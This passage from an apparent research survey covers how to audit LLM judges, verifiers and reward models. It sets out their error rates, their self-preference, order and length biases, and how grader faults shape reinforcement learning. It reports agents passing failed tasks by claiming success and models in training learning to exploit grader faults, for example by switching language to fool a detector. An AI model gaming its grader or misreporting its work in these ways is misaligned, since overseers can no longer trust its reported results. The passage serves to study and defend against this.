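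Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3, so a judge that relied on it would mark every correct answer wrong.

The human labels were less definitive than an exact key. In Hugging Face's *No Free Labels* collection, one analyst marked an explanation of two kinds of pension plan "Correct" and two marked it "Not sure". The study dropped the 13% of cases without a clear verdict, so its figures cover only the clearer ones.

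### How checking can still be easier than solving

Pandit and colleagues' conclusion seems to conflict with this. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own olympiad proofs. On nearly every problem, a model labeled a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when writing the proof. They take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

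The two findings compare different things. Suppose a judge can solve 60% of the problems, and correctly grades 95% of the work on those problems and 65% of the work on the rest. It grades 83% correctly overall, so checking is easier for it than solving, but it is also much worse at checking work on problems it can't solve.

The comparison also sets a low bar. A verifier that calls every step correct is right about exactly the steps that are correct, so its score equals the solving rate. It beats that rate as soon as it catches more wrong steps than it wrongly flags:

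checking rate − solving rate = (wrong steps caught − correct steps flagged) / all steps.

Across all three models' proofs, 58% of the steps were correct, so a grader that passed every step would have been right 58% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's error rates imply that it labeled about 75% of the steps correctly, though it passed more than half of the wrong ones.

The study's other findings are consistent with its results on reference answers. Verifiers that are poor at hard mathematics marked nearly every step correct. Longer reasoning raised the combined score *F* for the open model gpt-oss-120B from 61% at its lowest reasoning setting to 75% at its highest. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments brought no real gain. The labels count a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, even if the inference itself is sound, which may explain some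 of the false acceptances.

### Failed runs that end with a claim of success

In the computer-use study by Sun and colleagues, 23 of the 27 judges accepted failed runs at a higher rate than they rejected successful ones. The typical mistake was to pass an unfinished task because the agent said it was done. In one run, the agent had to use the command "git status". The command never appeared on the screen, but the run was still judged successful because the agent's account of its work was convincing.

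The judges saw the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Varying the number of screenshots from one to 16 changed accuracy by only two or three points, in no clear direction. So the judges depend heavily on what the agent wrote. The experiment doesn't show that the agent's closing claim in particular misleads them. An auditor could test this by editing only that claim.

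Three computer-science graduate students labeled each run after reading every screenshot, thought and action in it, and they agreed unanimously on 75% of the runs. Senior reviewers settled the others and discarded 109 runs with quality problems. When the reviewers rechecked 373 difficult runs, they found 18 wrong labels, or about 5%. The runs they didn't recheck presumably contain a few more.

Of those 373 runs, 284 became a harder test set, in which 70% of the runs are failures. On this set, Claude Opus 4.8 made each kind of error about 30% of the time, GPT-4o accepted 82.8% of the failures, and Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.5%. These figures measure how badly judges can do on deceptive runs, so they don't predict error rates in ordinary use.

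Sun and colleagues also report that judges get more lenient on long runs, but the evidence for this is weaker. On OSWorld, where scripts supply the labels, the accuracy of eight judges fell from 76% to 57% past 16 steps, and the reported false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. Accepted failures made up 88% of all the errors, and 88% of a 43% error rate is about 38%, close to the reported 37%. The "false-positive rate" therefore looks like a share of all runs rather than of failed runs. Such a rate would rise on long runs even if judges were no more lenient, because more of those runs fail. Some of the apparent errors may also be the scripts' mistakes, since Cui and colleagues found that the scripts in OSWorld-Verified marked many successful runs as failures.

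The web-browsing judges mentioned earlier rejected most of the successful long runs. Other judges might make the opposite error and accept failed ones, since five final screenshots may not be enough to confirm a long task. An auditor should measure both error rates at each run length before assuming either pattern.

### Single steps by agents that use tools

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs. The agents answered questions with search tools, called functions and handled customer requests. Each step has one of three labels: correct and useful (+1), neutral or exploratory (0), or wrong (−1). As in the olympiad study, steps that depend on a mistake count as wrong until the agent corrects it.

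The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. It correctly located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. Fan and colleagues found that both this model and the best open one, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, used the "correct" label too often, Qwen more so, and often gave it to neutral steps.

Accuracy alone is hard to interpret here because most of the steps are correct. The published statistics imply a share of about 63%, so a program that labeled every step +1 would beat eight of the 11 open models. On the function-calling tasks it would score about 77%, and only Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, both with extended reasoning, did clearly better. Leniency alone can't explain a score below the share of correct steps, because a model that labeled all the correct steps as correct would score at least that high.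 Llama 3.2 3B scored 35.3%, so it must have mislabeled over 40% of the correct steps.

Two annotators labeled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps, but they could see labels suggested by three language models. A separate group relabeled 100 runs without the suggestions and matched 84.1% of the original labels. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions did little harm. The suggestions could still explain some of the five-point difference. Two of the three models that supplied them, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the graders being tested.

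### Graders that reject too much

Leniency is common in these studies but far from universal. In an extreme case, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct graph coloring. Newer models can also be too strict. GPT-5.2 rejected 27% of the successful computer-use runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 19%. On the harder set, GPT-5.2 rejected 70% of the successful runs.

Sun and colleagues' figures show that GPT-5.2, as a judge, erred mostly by rejecting successful runs. With 440 successful runs and 579 failed ones, its rates work out to about 119 false rejections and 45 false acceptances, so accepted failures of every kind were 27% of its errors. This contradicts the paper's statement that accepting an incomplete task is the leading error of every judge and makes up at least 48% of its mistakes.

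GPT-5.2 was strict in the web-task study too. Rosset and colleagues replaced the older models in two existing judges with it and compared the verdicts with human labels on 140 runs. In the WebVoyager judge, false acceptances fell from 45% to 10% and false rejections rose from 24% to 44%, which raised J from 0.31 to 0.46. In WebJudge, false acceptances fell from 22% to 7%, but false rejections rose from 33% to 57%, and J dropped from 0.45 to 0.36. An auditor who looked only at false acceptances would have called both changes improvements.

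Their own Universal Verifier, also built on GPT-5.2, writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it receives the run. For each criterion it picks out the most relevant screenshots and checks the agent's claims against them. It then looks for side effects that nobody asked for. On the same 140 runs, it accepted 1% of the failures and rejected 32% of the successes. The team had developed the verifier on those runs, so the second set, 106 runs labeled by outside annotators, is the fairer test. On that set, it accepted 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes.

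The false rejection rate on the second set is very uncertain because the published accuracy implies that only about 17 of the 106 runs were successful. Five rejections out of 17 would be consistent with a true rate from 13% to 53%. The annotators also changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading the verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed errors they had missed, or the reasoning may have persuaded them to change correct verdicts. In either case, some of the verifier's apparent false rejections are debatable.

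Strictness distorts scores, as leniency does. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original judge passed 74.6% of the runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. Correcting the second figure with the verifier's error rates on the 106 runs, also by Fara-7B, gives about 49%. The verifier passed 71% of GPT-5's runs, and the same correction gives an impossible 103%. Either the verifier rejects a smaller share of GPT-5's successful runs than of Fara-7B's, or 17 successful runs were too few to measure the rejection rate.

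Training can also reduce one kind of grader error while increasing the other. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 97,000 judgments that several strong models had agreed on, then gave it a short round of reinforcement learning focused mostly on failed runs that looked successful. Its false acceptance rate fell from 40.1% to 14.0%, but its false rejection rate rose from 1.1% to 13.4%. Overall, J rose from 0.59 to 0.73.

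## Separating bias from justified preference

Developers often score several agents with a judge built on the same model as one of them. If that agent gets the highest marks, the judge may be biased, or the agent may have done the best work. Developers can distinguish these cases when they know the correct answer. The judge's preference for its own model's answer is justified if that answer is correct and the other model's is wrong, but not if the reverse is true.

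### Self-preference measured against correct answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families as judges. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models, from the small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and a set of short programming problems. The judges weren't told which model had written each answer. They saw every pair in both orders, and if a judge chose a different answer each time, the comparison counted as a tie.

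Models that solved more problems were more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the task. They also chose their own answers more often, and most of those choices were justified. When exactly one answer in a pair was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 97% of the time in mathematics, 84% on MMLU and 85% in programming.

A high justified share doesn't rule out bias. Suppose a judge's own answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 such pairs. If it always picks its own answer, 95% of its choices are justified, but it misses all five better answers. The share also falls against strong opponents. Against GPT-4o, only 45% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of its own answers were justified on MMLU, and 40% in programming.

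A more useful figure is how often a judge picks its own wrong answer when the other answer is correct. For Qwen2.5-72B this was 86% in mathematics, 73% on MMLU and 63% in programming. In mathematics and on MMLU, stronger models did this more often than weaker ones, although they gave fewer wrong answers. The 86% is probably too high. It weights all seven opponents equally, and the rate was exactly 100% against five of them, most likely because very few pairs met this condition. Against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small it was about 50%.

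Chen and colleagues then had five of the judges reason before giving a verdict. The table shows how often these judges, on average, chose their own wrong answer over a correct one.

| Task | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| MMLU | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| Programming | 52% | 32% | 11% |

The last column comes from versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Those models judged their own answers, which were wrong on different questions, so the column doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

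### Why hard questions look like self-preference

Every unjustified choice in that study involves a question the judge got wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are also the questions the judge is least able to judge. A judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would pick its own wrong answer in both presentation orders a quarter of the time, so the study would report a harmful self-preference of 25% for an unbiased judge.

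Their control replaces the judge's answer with someone else's mistake:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer is wrong and the opponent's is correct.
2. Record the probability that the judge picks its own answer, averaged over both orders.
3. Swap in another model's wrong answer to the same question, keep the opponent's answer, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

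A judge's excess preference for its own work is the difference between the average probability it gives its own wrong answers and the average it gives other models' wrong answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%, an excess of 20 percentage points.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. These are averages over the same 11 judges:

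| Task | Probability of picking own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Judges with a statistically significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39% | 2 points | 2 of 11 |
| MMLU | 49% | 7 points | 7 of 11 |
| Programming | 33% | 4 points | 7 of 11 |

Across the studies, the judges' uncertainty reportedly explains 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4% unexplained. The 89.6% matches a plain average of the reductions in self-preference across 50 combinations of judge and task. In some of these, the judge favored its own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Capping those reductions at 100% would leave about 15% unexplained.

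The excess also varied widely between judges. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 23 points on MMLU. For Qwen2.5-72B, it was 19 points on MMLU, 10 in programming and 20 in mathematics, though the mathematics figure rests on only 20 cases. Larger models still tended to show more self-preference after the correction, as Chen and colleagues had found before the correction.

Even the excess may not be entirely favoritism. In their earlier study, Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' mistakes are harder to catch, so a strong judge's wrong answer may be more convincing than the one that replaces it. Roytburg and colleagues checked this with two separate rules. The first allowed only replacements from the two models closest to the judge in ability, and the second allowed only replacements with the same wrong final answer. Averaged over the three tasks, the excess for Qwen2.5-72B fell from about 13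 points to 8 under either rule. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 4 points to 2 under the first rule but rose to 13 under the second. The general pattern held, but the estimate for a single judge depends on the choice of replacements.

Replacements from the judge's own family could also hide a bias, because several studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favor related models. Leaving those replacements out made almost no difference here.

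The control also weakens the case for reasoning as a remedy. With short reasoning, the five judges' average excess rose from about 2 points to 9 in mathematics, but fell from 13 to 3 on MMLU and from 5 to 2 in programming. These changes are approximate because the two conditions covered different numbers of questions.

### How overall accuracy can hide a bias towards one agent

The control helps explain why a judge errs, but the errors can make a leaderboard unfair whatever their cause. Suppose a judge scores two agents on 200 tasks each. Agent A runs on the same model as the judge, Agent B runs on a different model, and each succeeds on 120 tasks.

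| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs passed | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Correct runs failed | 4 of 120 (3.3%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Accuracy of the judge | 86% | 86% |
| Raw score | 70% | 50% |
| True success rate | 60% | 60% |

The judge is right 86% of the time for each agent, yet it scores A 20 points above an equally good competitor. Correcting both scores with the pooled error rates widens the gap to 28 points, because the correction divides the gap by the pooled J of 0.71.

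To find the cause, the auditor can show the judge another agent's failed runs on the 80 tasks that A failed. Suppose the judge passes 20 of these runs, or 25%. Then only 5 of the 30 points are specific to A's work, and most of the problem is that the judge can't assess tasks that its own model can't do. Disguising the author would barely help, but reference answers or a more capable judge might.

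Suppressing self-preference altogether would be a mistake, because much of it is justified. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) edited the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it judged its own news summaries against GPT-3.5's. One edit reversed 97% of the judge's unjustified choices of its own summaries, but also 47% of the justified ones and half of the verdicts in which it had rightly preferred GPT-3.5's summary. Three other models supplied the reference verdicts, so "justified" here means that this panel agreed with the judge.

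### Order, length and the examples in the prompt

An auditor can test for other biases in the same way, by holding correctness fixed and changing one feature at a time.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) tests the effect of answer order by showing a judge a factual and a false answer in both orders and comparing how often it picks the factual one. A judge that picks the factual answer 95% of the time when it comes second and 65% when it comes first has an average accuracy of 80% and an order effect of 30 percentage points. If a developer always put one agent's answer second, this judge would give that agent an unearned advantage.

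Such effects persist in fairly recent models. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unstable verdicts. In 794 of them it chose the second summary in both orders, and in one it chose the first in both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 unstable pairs and leaned less strongly towards the second summary. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) also tested five reward models by moving the correct option around in multiple-choice questions, and found deviations of 2% to 28% across positions.

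Testing a grader on pairs of answers gives only one accuracy figure. To measure false rejections and false acceptances separately, the auditor has to have the grader score answers one at a time. A test for length bias needs four versions of each item: correct and short, correct and long, wrong and short, and wrong and long. Comparing the two correct versions shows how length changes the rate of false rejections, and comparing the two wrong versions shows how it changes the rate of false acceptances. The auditor should relabel the long versions, as with any edited run.

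Fein and colleagues ran part of this test on grade-school mathematics. They paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of 171 words, then with the same correct answer lengthened to 477 words. Length shouldn't affect the choice, but it did in all five reward models. The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, which their developers had trained on data selected to remove a preference for length, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The researchers didn't lengthen the wrong answer, so the test can't show whether padding makes a wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

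The same study changed the answer's tone by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer included that phrase. Such a bias is worse in training, where a model can learn to exploit it.

Extra length can also add useful content. In *Judging the Judges*, three of five judges favored answers padded with filler, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five usually chose the complete one. An auditor who tested only cut-off answers would have missed that the judges treat filler differently.

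The examples in a judge's prompt can shift its verdicts even when the work it is judging stays the same. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B four example verdicts, varied how many were acceptances, and had it grade the same 200 answers to questions about videos. The rates below are calculated from their error counts.

| Examples accepted : rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy |
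|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 33 of 87 (38%) | 30 of 113 (27%) | 68.5% |
| 2 : 2, first set | 40 of 87 (46%) | 42 of 113 (37%) | 59.0% |
| 2 : 2, second set | 33 of 87 (38%) | 36 of 113 (32%) | 65.5% |
| 3 : 1 | 66 of 87 (76%) | 7 of 113 (6%) | 63.5% |

When three of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted three quarters of the wrong answers. Its accuracy was still between its scores with the two balanced sets of examples, because it also rejected far fewer correct answers. Using mostly rejections as examples had no matching effect. Results were similar on a second set of video questions.

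The evidence is thin because it comes from one small judge and one set of examples, which leaned towards acceptance and covered a different mix of question types. Two annotators produced the labels, and a language model settled their disagreements. In a solved game, an auditor could easily repeat the experiment with exact labels and many sets of examples.

### Preferences that an exact key can't judge

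When both answers are correct, the key can't be used to decide which is better. In the earlier Nim position with three winning moves, a judge might always prefer the one its own model played. Correctness can't explain that preference, since all three moves win, but the explanation that came with the preferred move may have been clearer.

Order and authorship are easier cases because neither should affect the verdict. If a judge changes its verdict when two answers swap places, at least one verdict is wrong, and we can tell this without an answer key. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of authorship on ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, using a task with no correct answers. The models chose ingredients for a story and then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, they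 showed no general self-preference once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same rating. Telling a judge that a selection was its own, instead of another model's, raised the average rating by about 0.4 points, regardless of which model had made it. All ten judges' ratings shifted in this direction, so a grader's prompt should not name the author.

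Bias is harder to separate from justified preference when judges score length, tone and helpfulness, because readers may reasonably care about them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge it tested on medical answers ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. The size of the effect didn't correspond to the quality of the answers, and three ways of measuring it gave different results. This pattern suggests bias, but it could also arise because a judge and its answers share a defensible view of what a good medical answer contains. An exact answer key could show whether the factual claims are correct, but not how much detail a patient needs.

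## Auditing graders that supply training rewards

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that the grader accepts and less likely to produce those it rejects. After a few hundred rounds, the model's outputs may look quite unlike the calibration set, and a grading error that affected 1% of its items may affect most of the new outputs. Developers therefore need to keep auditing a grader that supplies training rewards as the model changes.

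### How random errors weaken the learning signal

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, the grader scores each one, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. Attempts with a positive result become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

If the grader errs at random, with a probability that depends only on whether the attempt is correct, the average reward is the sensitivity for correct attempts and 1 − specificity for wrong ones. The difference between these averages is J, and subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward doesn't change that difference.

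The earlier grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. In a group where half the attempts are correct, exact rewards would put correct attempts 0.5 above the group's average and wrong ones 0.5 below it. This grader's rewards average 0.90 for correct attempts and 0.30 for wrong ones, which is 0.3 above and below the group's average of 0.60. Correct attempts still get higher rewards on average, but the training signal is only 0.6 times as strong, a factor equal to the grader's J.

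GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average difference then becomes J/σ, where σ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and *p* is the share of attempts accepted. In the paper's basic model, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, but a smaller J takes longer to reach it. When J = 0, the rewards provide no training signal, and a negative J trains the model towards wrong answers.

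They tested this by randomly flipping verdicts while Qwen2.5-3B trained on Python problems. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. Each row averages five runs.

| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J | Problems solved after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
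| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would catch up. The two rows with a J of 0.3 also differ, and false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this to their prediction for late in training, but under that prediction the grader with no false rejections should do better. Their formula for J/σ explains the difference better. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is about 1.56 if all the errors are false rejections and 0.68 if all are false acceptances.

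### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The Nim position with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 6 illustrates a different kind of error. The grader described earlier, which passes every move that takes one object and fails the rest, has a J of 0.92 there. A model trained on its verdicts would learn to take one object every time. If it chose at random among the four such moves, it would be right 75% of the time. With piles of 1, 2 and 7, where the only winning move takes four objects, it would always choose a losing move. The grader would accept all of its moves in both positions.

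*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors systematic because they depend on a property of the output. The grader's error rates can change as the model learns to produce or avoid that property during training, whereas the rates of random errors stay constant.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program checked each response against the exact answer, and the researchers added one fault at a time to its verdicts. They could therefore record the true success rate throughout. The table shows the share of 500 new questions answered correctly after training.

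| Fault added to the exact checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a word that tends to accompany sound working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
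| Accepts anything containing a word that tends to accompany poor working | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and the format fault mostly delayed learning, although OLMo finished well below the clean result when the checker rejected half its correct answers. Accepting near misses produced a plateau, because the false acceptance rate reached almost 100% by about step 50 and GRPO can't learn from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. The last fault caused a collapse, in which the models picked up the poor method that went with the word rather than only inserting the word into good solutions.

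To predict which of these will happen, Egashira and colleagues calculate a feature's "conditional advantage", the average exact advantage of the outputs that contain it:

C = (1/*n*) × Σ (exact reward − group average) / group standard deviation,

where the sum covers the *n* outputs with the feature. A positive C means that these outputs are better than average. They tested about 60 short phrases, each in a separate training run with a checker that accepted anything containing that phrase. Four of them show the pattern:

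| Outputs with the phrase before training | C | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

When a phrase had a positive C, it spread along with correct work and led to a plateau. When C was negative, a common phrase led to a collapse, while a rare one tended to disappear before it did harm. An auditor with exact labels can calculate C for any suspicious feature before training starts.

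Error rates measured before training poorly predicted how training would go. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer false acceptances at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it went worse. Another checker rejected every answer written in English, so its J was close to 0 at the start. Training still recovered, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to produce answers that the language detector misclassified.

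The harm a grader's fault does also depends on the starting model. The word that ruined both base models did no harm to an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, which never wrote it. But accepting near misses, which only held the base models back, made this model collapse at most of the tolerances tested. An audit with one model may therefore miss a fault that would show up with another.

All of these faults were artificial, and the task was simple arithmetic, but the pattern held across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter model.

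### Why some studies found little harm

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of attempts. Late in training, inverting 20% of groups lowered validation performance by less than one percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two. At 40% or more, performance dropped substantially. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the effect of inverting 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

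Inverting every grade in a group exactly reverses that group's learning signal. If this happens with probability *q*, the average signal is (1 − 2*q*) times the clean one, so it keeps the right direction as long as *q* is below 1/2. Inverting the grades of single attempts instead distorts the comparison within a group. At an error rate of 10%, the best validation score was 0.864 with errors on single attempts and 0.891 with errors on whole groups, compared with 0.900 for clean training. J is 0.8 in both cases, so it doesn't fully describe even random errors.

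The same study replaced the tests with LLM judges, whose errors did much more harm to training. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising as the true score fell. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct work, so both would have passed an audit that measured only sensitivity. The study did only one run per judge.

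In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi argue that sorting studies by type of error resolves most of the apparent conflicts between them. Random errors mostly slow learning. If the model can learn to trigger false acceptances, training plateaus or collapses. Systematic errors that the model can't exploit for reward either lower accuracy gradually or do little damage.

Two studies illustrate that last group. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive*, the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8 points with 100%. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20 points, and false acceptances didn't grow over 800 steps. The false acceptances were concentrated in a few tasks, and repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about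 half of them, so an auditor should check the rate for each task as well as the average.

The survey's explanation is convincing for the controlled experiments, but it doesn't cover every result. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi point out that those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to the analysis by Rad and colleagues, final accuracy under such a penalty should depend on J, so longer training might not close the gap. It is harder to explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped at random, which still leaves a J of 0.4. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B lost less than four points at a flip rate of 40%.

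The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and none examined graders that score agents' runs during training.

### Graders that get worse as the model improves

A grader can lose accuracy even if the model never finds a weakness to exploit. In the earlier comparison by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B graded mathematics solutions without a reference answer, and the share of wrong solutions it rejected fell from 0.68 for a weak model to 0.17 for a strong one. If its sensitivity were 0.90 for both models, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07, and random errors at those rates would leave about an eighth of the signal it gave for the weak model.

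That comparison used different models, not one model at successive stages of training, so it supports the idea without proving it. Gupta and Joshi cite more direct evidence from a study that trained a model on medical questions using a rubric and a weak judge. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. These percentages are estimates, because a panel of other language models supplied the reference verdicts.

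### Running the audit during training

In a solved domain, a program can score every output that the model produces, so the auditor can watch the grader's errors as they develop:

1. Measure both error rates on outputs from the model that is about to be trained.
2. Train that model in the solved domain using only the grader's reward, with the same algorithm and settings as in the real run.
3. Score every output with the exact checker as well, but keep those scores out of the training.
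4. Plot the average grader reward, the average exact reward and the gap between them.
5. At set intervals, give the current model new problems and measure both error rates again.
6. Repeat the run with other random seeds, once with exact rewards and once with random ones.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) followed much of this plan. The model began with an exact reward of 0.731. Training on the exact reward for 150 steps raised it to 0.871 on average, and training on an LLM judge's reward raised it to 0.865. With one deliberately weakened checker, the reported reward reached 0.940 while the exact reward fell to 0.667. Output length stayed unremarkable, so a developer monitoring only length would have missed the problem.

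The gap needs careful reading. For pass-or-fail verdicts, if θ is the true success rate,

gap = (1 − θ) × false acceptance rate − θ × false rejection rate.

The gap between the grader's reward and the true success rate θ can be zero because the two kinds of error cancel out, as they do for the earlier grader when θ is 75%. The gap also changes as the model improves, even if the grader doesn't. A better warning sign is a grader reward above the value that the original error rates predict, which is 0.30 + 0.60θ for this grader. Suppose the model succeeds 50% of the time and the grader accepts 80% of its outputs instead of the predicted 60%. If the grader still accepts 90% of correct work, its false acceptance rate has risen from 30% to 70%, and its J has fallen from 0.60 to 0.20.

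Rewards on different scales need a different comparison. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning, tracked the rolling correlation between the training reward and the true reward, and how much the training reward rose without a matching rise in the true reward. The training reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The correlation ended at −0.02, so the two were moving independently.

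The judge's reward and the true reward should be computed on the same outputs. Plesner and colleagues compared the judge's reward on training problems with the true score on validation problems, so part of the gap they found could come from differences between the two sets of problems. They also tracked the judges' precision, the share of accepted work that is correct. Precision changes whenever the model improves, so the two error rates are easier to interpret.

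A short trial may end before the model finds a fault. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. The audit run should therefore be at least as long as the real training run. Single checkpoints can also mislead. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one model's rating by its own grader rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by a common reference judge fell from 803 to 502. In the last ten steps alone, that reference rating fell by 76 points while another model's rose by 128, which reversed the two models' order.

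A better model produces fewer wrong outputs. A batch of 256 outputs with a 90% success rate contains about 26 wrong ones. Even if the grader rejected all of them, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as 13%, so the auditor should pool batches or generate more outputs.

It also helps to record how often the grader gives every attempt in a group the same reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports this rate alongside the share of tied pairs. A rising rate could mean that the model has mastered the problems or that the grader now accepts everything, and the exact reward shows which.

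The run with random rewards guards against a different mistake, which is treating an improved score as proof that the grader was informative. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped.

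If the developer also updates the grader during training, the auditor should repeat the error measurements after each update. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stalls.

### When the gap grows

The remedy depends on the kind of error. For random errors with known rates, *Noise-corrected GRPO* rescales the learning signal to undo the shrinkage by J. The correction is exact on average when the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean, and approximate when it also divides by the standard deviation. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested such corrections against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

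Exact checks can also decide part of the reward. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes the most common answer in each group of answers and rewards it only if Lean verifies it. If Lean can't, the method penalizes that answer and compares the remaining ones with each other. On first attempts, the resulting models did about as well as models trained with the correct answers. The method needs only one Lean check per group, but it still relies on a faithful translation of the problem into Lean.

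Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. When they did this every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required an exact check every second step. In most cases the models still learned to trigger the fault and combined it with correct work, so the faulty checker's false acceptance rate rose to 100%. A developer who saw the true success rate recover and went back to the faulty checker alone would be training on a reward that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

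## Whether the results carry over to tasks without exact answers

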